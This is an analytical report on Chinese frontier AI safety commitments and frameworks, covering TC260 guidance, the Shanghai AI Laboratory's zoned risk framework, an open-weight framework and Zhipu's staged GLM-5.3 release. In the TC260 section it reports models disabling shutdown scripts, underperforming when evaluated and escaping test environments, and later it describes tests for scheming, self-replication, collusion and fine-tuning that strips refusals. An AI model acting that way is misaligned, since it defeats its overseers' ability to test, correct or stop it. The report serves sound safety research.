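# Chinese frontier AI safety frameworks and how far they specify safeguards in advance

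## What Chinese developers have promised and what the state recommends

In a frontier AI safety framework, a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will assess and respond to severe risks from those models. "Severe" usually means harm on the scale of a biological weapon, a large automated cyberattack or a model that escapes its operators' control. American companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023. Chinese companies have mostly signed joint pledges instead. A Chinese state standards committee has issued guidance, and research bodies in China have done much of the framework writing.

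Most frameworks pair a level of risk with safeguards, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, screening users' requests, and restricting access. A safeguard is pre-specified if the framework names it before the risk arises and requires it once a model reaches a stated level of risk.

Tests might show that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If its developer had promised beforehand that any such model would screen every request about biology, an outsider could find out fairly easily whether the screening exists. If the developer had promised only to make misuse unlikely before release, without saying how, an outsider would need evidence of how well the safeguards hold up, and the developer holds most of that evidence. If it had promised only to consider suitable measures, an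 outsider would have almost nothing to check.

Attackers change their methods, though, and a filter that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. A developer that named a particular filter in advance could end up following the letter of its policy with an obsolete tool. Stating only the required result lets the developer switch to better safeguards, but it also puts off deciding what is good enough until shortly before a launch, when the company has the most reason to be lenient with itself.

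How detailed a framework is and whether it binds anyone are separate questions. A developer can commit itself to safeguards, while a body with no models of its own can recommend what developers should do. Even a very precise recommendation constrains nobody if no company has adopted it.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, co-wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework. It also wrote the November 2026 framework for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, with the developer Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). The group reports on Chinese safety practice too, through newsletters, a risk-monitoring platform and a *State of AI Safety in China* report, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. Some of the fullest accounts of the field therefore come from one of its participants.

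### The Seoul commitments

Most safety frameworks resulted from voluntary pledges that the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government published the pledges as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The commitments are most demanding on thresholds. A signatory must state the point at which a severe risk from its model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose that point. It may define the threshold by the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, as long as someone can assess whether the model has crossed it.

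Each signatory promises to explain how it will identify and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds. The text gives examples, such as changing how a system behaves and putting strong security around unreleased model weights, but does not tie them to specific thresholds. Two companies could therefore set the same threshold, adopt quite different safeguards and both meet the commitment. The example about weights is also of limited use to a developer that plans to publish them.

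Signatories must then describe what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They may continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk is below that threshold. In the extreme case, where no mitigation can achieve this, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all, which is the only consequence the commitments fix in advance. The Seoul text therefore specifies a result but leaves each company to set the threshold, choose its safeguards and judge whether they have brought the model back under it.

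Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the commitments had approached other Chinese companies beforehand. The start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The UK government last added names to its list on 7 February 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, which covers the first three months of that year, counts three Chinese signatories.

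### The Chinese industry's own commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a domestic text, the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance of China. The alliance is a consortium of companies with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank belonging to China's industry ministry. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek, as well as all three Chinese companies on the Seoul list.

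According to Concordia AI's summary, the signatories promised to set up processes for identifying and mitigating risk throughout a model's development. They also promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously (including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), protect data and infrastructure, open themselves to outside oversight, and support research on the safety of AI agents and robots. Singer compared the text with the Seoul commitments and found passages so similar that he thought Seoul had directly inspired it. He also found that the Chinese text had more thorough security requirements for data and critical infrastructure, and added a commitment to adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source projects.

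The word "appropriate" leaves the choice of measure to later judgement. More importantly, both Singer and Concordia AI note that the Chinese text puts much less weight on thresholds than the Seoul commitments do. A signatory promises to have a safety team and to run tests, both of which an outsider could verify. Neither Singer nor Concordia AI describes a rule for what a signatory must do when a test goes badly. The Seoul commitments at least require each company to write such a rule for itself.

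Singer suggests that the pledge left out fixed limits because they might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown on its technology companies. This is a reasonable guess, but his point about the pledge's likely influence is stronger. Working groups of the same alliance drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and their recommendations later fed into binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance's voluntary pledges may therefore be early drafts of regulation.

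CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledges, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluation. It referred them to two American frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent but noted that the commitments have no binding enforcement.

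The companies restated the commitments in the summer of 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, including CAICT, that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, by then probably the Chinese developer best known abroad, did not sign it. The association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own at the time, so it was poorly placed to enforce the commitments.

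The alliance has since turned to agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions a separate set of agent safety commitments with 13 Chinese signatories.

### Who has published a framework

The most visible duty of a Seoul signatory is to publish a safety policy, and no Chinese signatory had done so through 2025. In October 2025, AI Frontiers described compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by an American group that evaluates AI models, showed twelve companies with a published policy and six signatories without one in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The six included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and three from other countries,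 Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. South Korea's NAVER and the Emirati company G42 had both published policies.

METR counts only published frameworks for managing severe AI risks. It treats IBM separately, for instance, because IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing such a framework. A developer with careful internal procedures but no published framework would count as having none.

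Both counts also predate November 2026, when Zhipu put its name to the framework for open-weight models. Zhipu's record is therefore no longer entirely blank, though co-writing a framework for a whole class of models is not the same as adopting a policy for its own. Neither count covers anything MiniMax or 01.AI may have published in 2026.

Developers can also take precautions they never promised. Concordia AI's 2026 briefs report a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September, and in October a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the offensive cyber abilities of the start-up Moonshot's Kimi models. These are safeguards, or the beginnings of them, but they are decisions about particular models and organisations, so an outsider can't tell from them what the same company will do with its next, more capable system.

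Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after that year's World AI Conference, offers a partial explanation for the thin record. It reports that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. Several people also told Asia Society's staff that American chip restrictions leave the laboratories with less computing power for testing. If compliance drives the laboratories, the state's requirements matter a great deal, and Asia Society found that the authorities were still occupied mainly with information security and politically sensitive content. Officials' attention may be widening, however. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

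### What the state recommends

The closest thing to a national statement on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 has released a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, appeared on 14 September 2026.

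The state's framework covers far more than a company's safety framework does. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology (false outputs, poisoned training data, faulty chips), those that arise from its use, and secondary effects on society, which extend to AI escaping human control. The risks it lists also include terrorists' weapons, biased data and interrupted chip supplies.

The framework's key passage on matching safeguards to risk is a principle near the beginning. Risks are to be graded by the scenario in which an AI system is used, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and measures are then to be matched to the grade. Version 2.0 introduced this idea in 2025. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists that version's five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.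 Version 3.0 keeps the three grading factors and has an appendix on grading principles.

Two of those factors, scenario and scale, describe how people use a system. Company frameworks more often start from what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because a developer that has released the weights cannot choose the scenario or limit the number of users. TC260 recognises part of this problem. It warns that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of an open-source model, and that the developer cannot then update or repair every copy. It also criticises the safety rules of closed models as opaque and difficult for outsiders to audit.

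The grading principle does not specify measures for any grade. The chapter on technical countermeasures is organized by the source of a risk (inherent, application or secondary) rather than its severity, so its structure does not link measures to grades either. SESEC expected the grading principle to lead to new national and sector standards, and pointed to one already in preparation on how to classify and grade AI applications. Such standards could assign particular safeguards to particular grades.

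The main addition in version 3.0 is its coverage of agents. Version 3.0 highlights the misuse of an agent's identity and permissions, plans that drift from the user's intention, hijacked or poisoned tools, and corrupted memory. The longest of its three appendices is a risk management framework for agents. Elsewhere, TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, that deliberately did worse when they noticed an evaluation, and that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score.

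The language on the gravest risks is firm about aims but vague about how to achieve them. AI must always remain under human control, and the response to any risk that threatens human survival should be timely. For catastrophic risk, the drafters call for active study of principles that everyone could agree on, so the rules have yet to be written. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that version 2.0 discussed catastrophic risks and open-source models more fully, so the direction is consistent across editions.

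None of this is compulsory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains that the framework is a voluntary benchmark, which regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. A company that ignores it breaks no law by doing so, but regulators may still judge its products against it. Wen also defends the framework's flexibility, and his argument is close to a principled case against specifying safeguards in advance. He holds that safety and innovation have no fixed point of balance, and that the level of safeguards should depend on the specific risks that come to light as the technology develops.

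The case for letting companies choose their own safeguards would be stronger if someone could reliably check those safeguards. Officials describe a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. But in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a broadcast report on China National Radio's website, Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data and technology centre named regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails as one of the gaps in the testing regime that urgently needed filling.

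## How the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework links risk levels to safeguards

The Shanghai framework attaches an action to each level of risk, whereas TC260 recommends grading risks but assigns no measures to the grades. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the framework with Concordia AI. They published version 1.0 in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026.

The framework has six stages. A developer first identifies the risks its model could pose, then sets thresholds for them. In the analysis stage it tests the model against those thresholds, and in the evaluation stage it uses the results to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The zone determines the mitigations, which are the fifth stage. The last stage, governance, covers the people and committees responsible for the other five. AI45Lab's *Publications*, a web page from the laboratory's safety group,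 lists these stages for the original framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the companion document for downloadable models, describes the same six in version 2.0, so the revision kept the overall design.

### Identifying risks and setting thresholds

The laboratory sorts risks into four domains by their source, according to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a web summary. Misuse risks come from malicious outsiders. Loss-of-control risks come from a model's own tendency to undermine human control, although the domain also includes a gradual weakening of oversight. Accident risks come from operator mistakes or model misjudgments in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a poor fit between widely used AI and existing institutions.

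E-T-C analysis turns these broad dangers into specific scenarios by identifying the deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. The environment includes who uses the model, which rules apply to them and how much oversight there is. The threat source might be a criminal, a misaligned model or an operator's mistake. The enabling capability is whatever the model must be able to do for the harm to occur. Analysts look especially for "bottleneck" capabilities, without which the scenario could not happen. Because risk also depends on the environment, a model can become more dangerous without gaining new capabilities if someone moves it to a setting with less oversight.

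Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports the first round of tests under the framework, describes several environments for cyberattacks. In one, criminals hide behind anonymous hosting services and gather public information about their targets. In another, attackers run a botnet with more than 50 control points. In a third, a state agency works from isolated servers with a private stock of undisclosed software flaws. A model that is good at exploiting flaws could help attackers in all of these environments, but the likely damage differs greatly.

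The thresholds are red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is getting close to a red line. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper named after the principle that safety should advance in step with capability, like a line at 45 degrees. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need "more rigorous assurance mechanisms and safety protocols". *Towards AI-45° Law* doesn't name those protocols where it introduces the line. It presents the idea as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's, and says that setting the thresholds will take scientific consensus on what the risks are.

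The Shanghai framework makes the lines more concrete by treating a yellow line as a threat scenario, a combination of environment, threat source and capability that could lead to a red-line outcome. According to Tse and colleagues, version 2.0 specifies red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Their list does not include accidents or systemic risks, which are two of the framework's four domains.

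Defining a threshold by an outcome makes it clear what the developer is trying to prevent, but makes it harder to test whether a model has crossed the threshold. An evaluator can measure whether a model solves a hacking exercise, but the likelihood that the model would lead to a serious attack on a power grid also depends on who the attackers are, what else they have and how well the grid's operators defend it. Evaluators have to infer that likelihood from the exercise, and two careful evaluators could disagree.

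### From a zone to a safeguard

After testing, the developer assigns a zone. The table combines the definitions in the July 2025 test report with the yellow-zone measures that Tse and colleagues attribute to version 2.0.

| Zone | Required response | Safeguards named |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment | Continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Identity checks on users; limits on what goes into and comes out of the API; oversight of where and how people deploy the model |
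| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until mitigation is adequate | The suspension itself |

An API lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. All the yellow-zone safeguards depend on the developer controlling the API or the deployment around it, so models with downloadable weights need different safeguards.

The framework specifies its red-zone response most fully in advance, and outsiders can see whether a model has been released. But the developer may choose to halt only deployment and continue development, which would be much harder for outsiders to see. Someone must also decide when mitigation is adequate and the suspension can end.

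In the yellow zone, the framework requires stronger mitigation but seems to leave the choice of measures to the developer. Tse and colleagues call the three named measures a "toolkit", which suggests a set to choose from more than a checklist. Identity checks are the easiest to verify, since anyone who opens an account can see whether the company asks for identification. Limits on inputs and outputs are harder to judge from outside. A company could block a few obvious requests for malware and truthfully say it had restricted its API, even if a determined user could get the same help by rephrasing the question. Oversight of deployment could mean anything from reading customers' applications to inspecting how they use the model every day.

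The green zone has the loosest monitoring requirement, but monitoring still matters there because a model that tested as harmless may have abilities the tests missed, or its users may connect it to tools that make it more capable. The developer then needs enough information from monitoring to reconsider the model's classification.

The developer also decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Tse and colleagues say that the governance section of version 2.0 focuses on the developer's internal processes, such as risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability. An internal board can be strict, particularly if it can stop a launch over the product team's objections, but the company is still judging its own safeguards, as it does under the Seoul commitments.

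The description of the zones changes slightly between the two documents. The 2025 test report calls for suspending work on red-zone models, while Tse and colleagues refer to "extraordinary measures such as development and deployment restrictions". They also say that a yellow-zone model needs authorisation, which is not in the 2025 definition. The first change would make the framework more permissive and the second stricter. However, both may only reflect how the documents summarise the framework, since neither is the framework itself.

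The named yellow-zone safeguards suit some risks better than others. Checking a customer's identity could deter someone who wants help with a cyberattack, but it does little to stop a model from copying itself to another machine, because the threat comes from the model and the customer may be innocent. It is also a weak defence against manipulation by a chatbot, where the verified user is often the person at risk. Limits on outputs could help with manipulation, and oversight of deployment could help with self-replication, for example by restricting which machines a model can reach. A developer facing either risk would still have to work out most of the details itself.

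### The July 2025 tests

The laboratory's first tests covered 18 models available by 10 July 2025, none of them its own. Six came from Alibaba, four from Meta, two each from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and Mistral. Thirteen were open models.

The tests covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. No test covered accidents, the framework's fourth domain.

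The laboratory applied E-T-C analysis in its cyber tests. In the first experiment, it gave each model 40 capture-the-flag exercises from CyBench, a collection of professional-level challenges. In such exercises, a contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model controlled a computer loaded with hacking tools, had unrestricted internet access and could install more software. The threat source was a moderately knowledgeable attacker using the model to exploit known flaws. The second experiment tested whether a model could attack more independently, going from analysing a vulnerability to producing a working exploit on its own. The laboratory also measured the models' security knowledge with several question banks, the largest containing almost 48,000 questions.

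To compare the models' overall capability, the laboratory combined many benchmarks into one score. It first rescaled the results on each benchmark linearly, so that the lowest-scoring of the tested models got 0 and the highest-scoring got 1. General benchmarks, in subjects such as coding and mathematics, made up half of the combined score, and benchmarks specific to the risk area made up the other half.

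Rescaling scores between the group's lowest and highest works for ranking models but can't supply a fixed threshold, because each model's score depends on which others are tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored 50.0 on a set of graduate-level science questions where the lowest score was 25.2 and the highest 77.8, giving it a rescaled score of about 0.47. Adding a new model that scored 95 would lower GPT-4o's rescaled score to about 0.36 without any change in its capabilities. A yellow line must stay fixed when a stronger model is added, so it needs some other measure.

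No model crossed a red line. Every model was in the green zone for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research. Most were also green for self-replication and for deception and scheming, but several reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion because they shifted the opinions of the people or models they talked to. The laboratory gave no zone for collusion because it considers collusion a systemic risk that can't be assessed from a single model's capabilities.

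The biological and chemical result was less definite, because Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. It said a firmer conclusion would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. The difficulty, again, is that the thresholds depend on outcomes. The tests measured what the models knew about dangerous agents and how well they could find errors in laboratory procedures, but not how much closer that would bring a real attacker to a weapon. The zone definitions contain no rule for undecided cases, so a developer could carry on as though such a model were green instead of taking the cautious course of treating it as yellow until more was known.

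Some of these tests also measured something narrower, or more mixed, than their names suggest. The hazardous-knowledge tests measured both how much a model knew and how readily it refused improper requests. A model could therefore do badly because it knew a lot or because it refused too little, and better refusal training would address only the second problem. The test of uncontrolled AI research checked for models that appear to follow their developers' aims while secretly pursuing another. A green result is mildly reassuring about hidden aims, but the test did not measure whether a model could speed up AI research.

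The models in these tests are now well over a year old, so the all-green result for cyber offence is a poor guide to current systems. In July 2025, the laboratory had already noticed that newer models were scoring gradually lower on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

### What followed a yellow result

Under the framework, a yellow classification should lead to stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. All of these models were already available when the laboratory classified them in July 2025, so the classifications could not control their first release. The laboratory could not add safeguards itself because it had developed none of the models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still ran their five models on their own servers and could have tightened access, but they would have done so under their own policies, not because of the laboratory's classifications. The laboratory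 urged the field as a whole to take "collective action" on the risks.

It is therefore hard to find a safeguard in a released model that was adopted because of a yellow result. The closest example is Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. Zhipu first let selected security partners examine the model, and withheld the full weights until it had finished its safety evaluations. This closely matches controlled deployment. But Tse and colleagues, who include Zhipu staff, attribute the decision to the model's potential for both helpful and harmful use, and don't say that anyone had placed it in the yellow zone. The framework may have influenced Zhipu, or Zhipu may have made the same choice independently.

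Liu, Yu and colleagues published version 1.5 of the test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, on 15 February 2026. It covers five risk areas instead of the earlier report's seven, but it deals with safeguards more directly, because it proposes and tests mitigations as well as measuring the risks. AI45Lab describes version 1.5 as an incremental update with newer models and benchmarks, so it applies the framework a second time rather than setting new rules.

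A rule that yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards is only useful if developers can find out which safeguards work. Testing mitigations can provide that information, which a list of risky models does not. If the laboratory can show that a particular measure reliably brings a model back to green, a later version of the framework could require that measure by name. A developer would still have to adopt the measure and check that it works on a different model with real users.

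The laboratory has also released software that could make such checks easier. AI45Lab offers DeepSafe, an evaluation toolkit with more than 25 datasets, and DeepScan, which helps diagnose problems in a model. Outside researchers can use both tools, which gives the public some way to check a developer's account of its own tests. However, developers can train their models to do well on published tests.

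### Monitoring models after release

Concordia AI runs a separate Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks released models over time. Its first results covered 15 developers and four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, the platform gives a model a Risk Index.

*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's account of the 2025 launch, reports that the highest risk index reached by any model so far rose in a year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. These record highs can never fall, and a single riskier model can raise them, so the increases don't show that the average model became riskier.

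Developers' records varied widely. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in every area. Both families include very capable models, so the index evidently reflects how safely a model behaves as well as what it can do. Indices for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families spiked early and then declined. A developer can therefore correct a high score in its next model, whether or not a framework requires it.

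By May 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The Shanghai framework's named yellow-zone measures also focus more on preventing misuse, since most of them are ways of managing customers. Developers everywhere have had more practice at refusing harmful requests than at controlling models that act on their own, so the framework did not necessarily cause the pattern Concordia reported.

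Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The previous year's increase was 17% to 50%. Some of the latest rise could come from the new version measuring risk differently, but it is large enough to deserve attention even after a generous allowance for that.

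Crossing a threshold on the platform does not by itself oblige a developer to act. Concordia AI is an outside evaluator and cannot restrict or withdraw a model, so its results serve as a public warning. A developer that had adopted the Shanghai framework would have to reassess a model that crossed a yellow line, and could then tighten access to the copy on its own servers.

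## Safeguards for models whose weights are released

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, monitor their requests, cut off abusers and, if something goes badly wrong, shut the model down. It can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded and runs on their own machine, and it cannot recall the file. The Shanghai framework's yellow-zone measures therefore cannot be applied to downloaded copies.

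A model's training to refuse dangerous requests is preserved when its weights are released. But many users fine-tune open models, which means training them further on their own data, and this can remove the refusals. It can happen unintentionally, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. Once someone has shared an unsafe version, others can download it without needing the skill to make one.

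A framework for open-weight models therefore has to focus on what the developer does before release and whether it releases the weights at all. Concordia AI and Zhipu wrote theirs only for models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of frontier models. It covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control and systemic risks, because they saw no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes either worse. That is debatable for loss of control, since the developer of a closed model can at least shut it down if it misbehaves. However, the red lines they borrowed from the Shanghai framework include loss of control, so a developer following their framework would still hold back a model that crossed that line.

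### Lower thresholds

Suppose a model could plan most of an attack on a hospital's network but refuses when asked. If the developer offers the model only through an API, it can treat those refusals and its power to ban accounts as part of the protection. If it plans to publish the weights, it must assume someone will remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They would judge the open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do after fine-tuning.

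They specify in advance that the thresholds should be lower, but not by how much. They recommend a "holistic judgment" across several factors instead of a separate test for each, and they allow the thresholds to rise again if the open-source community gets better at spotting threats.

The framework adds a fourth factor to the environment, threat source and capability of E-T-C analysis: societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Examples include DNA suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences, stronger cyber defences and a public that knows how to spot misinformation. A release crosses the threshold when the other three factors together exceed society's resilience, so a model that is too dangerous to release one year might be acceptable a few years later.

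This makes sense as a description of risk, but it is hard to use as a threshold. Resilience has no agreed unit. Tse and colleagues also refer to "the receiving society", but a published model is available to every society at once, including those with poorly defended hospitals. A developer that used the least resilient country as its benchmark might never release a frontier model, while one that used its home country might release almost anything. The framework also treats open release as a way to strengthen resilience, because it puts capable models in defenders' hands. That may well be true, but a developer that wants to publish a model could use it as a justification.

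### Tests before release

The framework is firmest about worst-case testing, in which the developer, or an auditor with full access to the weights, tampers with the model much as an attacker would and measures what it can then do. Ordinary testing shows only the least a model might do in the wrong hands. Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also want developers to estimate, before training starts, how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, because research has found that this difference grows with model size. Outsiders can repeat the tampering tests once the weights are public, which is rarely possible with closed models, but by then the release cannot be reversed.

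Marginal-risk testing measures how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Here the framework comes close to specifying safeguards in advance. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below that level needs only lighter measures.

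The weakness of measuring a model against its competitors is that it could drop from the strictest tier to the lightest simply because they improve. A model that only matches a closed one may also still add considerable risk, because the closed model's owner may be guarding its most dangerous abilities carefully. Tse and colleagues recognise a related problem, that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and ask developers to review the trend periodically. They also want developers to retest a model after any material change to its training, tools or method of release.

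### The zones

The test results lead to a zone, as in the Shanghai framework, but the zone now decides how the developer may release the weights.

| Zone | Release | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full release of the weights | Risk is acceptable even for modified versions; the developer documents the model and follows up reports of its effects |
| Yellow | Restricted or staged release | The developer and hosting platforms apply mitigations; options include access for vetted researchers, approved uses only, or an API while the developer evaluates a weight release |
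| Red | Suspension or postponement | The developer re-evaluates the model; if the weights are already out, the response falls to the wider ecosystem |

The green zone is stricter than it looks. Current safeguards often fail against tampering, so a model that has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it should not qualify. The yellow zone is much looser. A developer could satisfy it by keeping a model behind an API indefinitely, but a staged release that puts the full weights online a few weeks later might also satisfy it. The table does not specify the conditions for moving from one stage to the next, or what a re-evaluation in the red zone would have to show before the developer could go ahead.

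### Which safeguards last

Tse and colleagues have the most confidence in filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated". In the studies they cite, models trained from the start on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing information in a document or through a search tool, and researchers do not yet know which training material produces which capability.

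Safeguards added later in development are less dependable. Developers can try to make trained refusals harder to remove, but nobody has yet made this work robustly. "Unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, has often only hidden that knowledge. Anthropic researchers have tried confining selected abilities to modules that a developer could withhold at release, but so far only at small scale. Many developers also supply a guard model, a separate program that screens requests and answers. A malicious user can leave it out, but it helps companies that want to run the model safely.

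When releasing a model's weights, the developer chooses where to distribute them and what documentation to provide. Afterwards, it can look for watermarks that help trace copies, or study abuse of its own API for hints of how people are using the downloaded version. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face take over identity checks. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring of released models remains underdeveloped, and that restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

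The governance chapter also extends responsibility to the companies that adapt, host and deploy a developer's model. Like the developer, they need review committees and incident plans. The framework leaves open who should answer for harm done with a modified version. One governance recommendation is specific enough to check: a model's documentation should disclose whether the model uses extended internal reasoning, and whether safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final answer.

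The framework ranks safeguards by durability but does not require any specific safeguard for a given zone. A yellow-zone model needs "a set of mitigation measures", but the developer chooses the set. A developer could leave out data filtering, which Tse and colleagues consider the most durable measure, and still follow the framework.

### Whether Zhipu has bound itself

Zhipu employees contributed to the framework, but it is worded as a recommendation. Developers "should" test and "should" consider staged release, and the contributors invite others to build on their work. The zone table is worded more firmly, but it applies to open-weight developers in general. Zhipu never commits to classifying its own GLM models this way or to suspending one that reaches the red zone.

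The document does not fulfil Zhipu's Seoul pledge. It has much of the required content, including red lines, an assessment method and a consequence for crossing a line, but it is not a policy for Zhipu's own models and does not mention Seoul. Its red-zone row also covers only release, whereas the Seoul promise to halt covers development too. Zhipu could fix most of this with a short statement that adopts the framework, sets the company's own thresholds and names who decides.

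### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu faced this kind of decision three months before the framework appeared, when it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because of the model's hacking ability. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the company's own test results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
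| ExploitBench (building attacks on flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the leading American models at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them, though exploitation was where it had improved most over its predecessor. Both GLM models share the same base, so all the gains came from later training. Zhipu described the cyber ability as emergent and said it had grown faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, so this was only partly an accident.

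Zhipu's launch post promised the model's weights "in two weeks", according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, which lists Zhipu's API and coding products as the initial ways to use the model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, who worked with the model in controlled settings while the company tested and strengthened its protections.

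*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Zhipu's protections for GLM-5.3 included systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Screening and monitoring protect the version on Zhipu's servers, but someone who downloads the model can run it without either. Zhipu acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after release.

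The weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3* that they did not come under the permissive MIT licence Zhipu had used for GLM-5.2, and that the model needs very powerful hardware. The hardware requirement supports the framework's point that the largest open models mainly help attackers with money and expertise. But this barrier is weakening. The model's Hugging Face page has since listed 37 compressed versions, which generally need less memory, and about 410,000 downloads in a month.

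Zhipu published the weights of a smaller model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash, under an MIT licence while the release of the full GLM-5.3's weights was still pending, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A weaker model may well deserve a lighter process, but if Zhipu had stated a threshold beforehand, outsiders could have seen why one model had to wait and the other did not.

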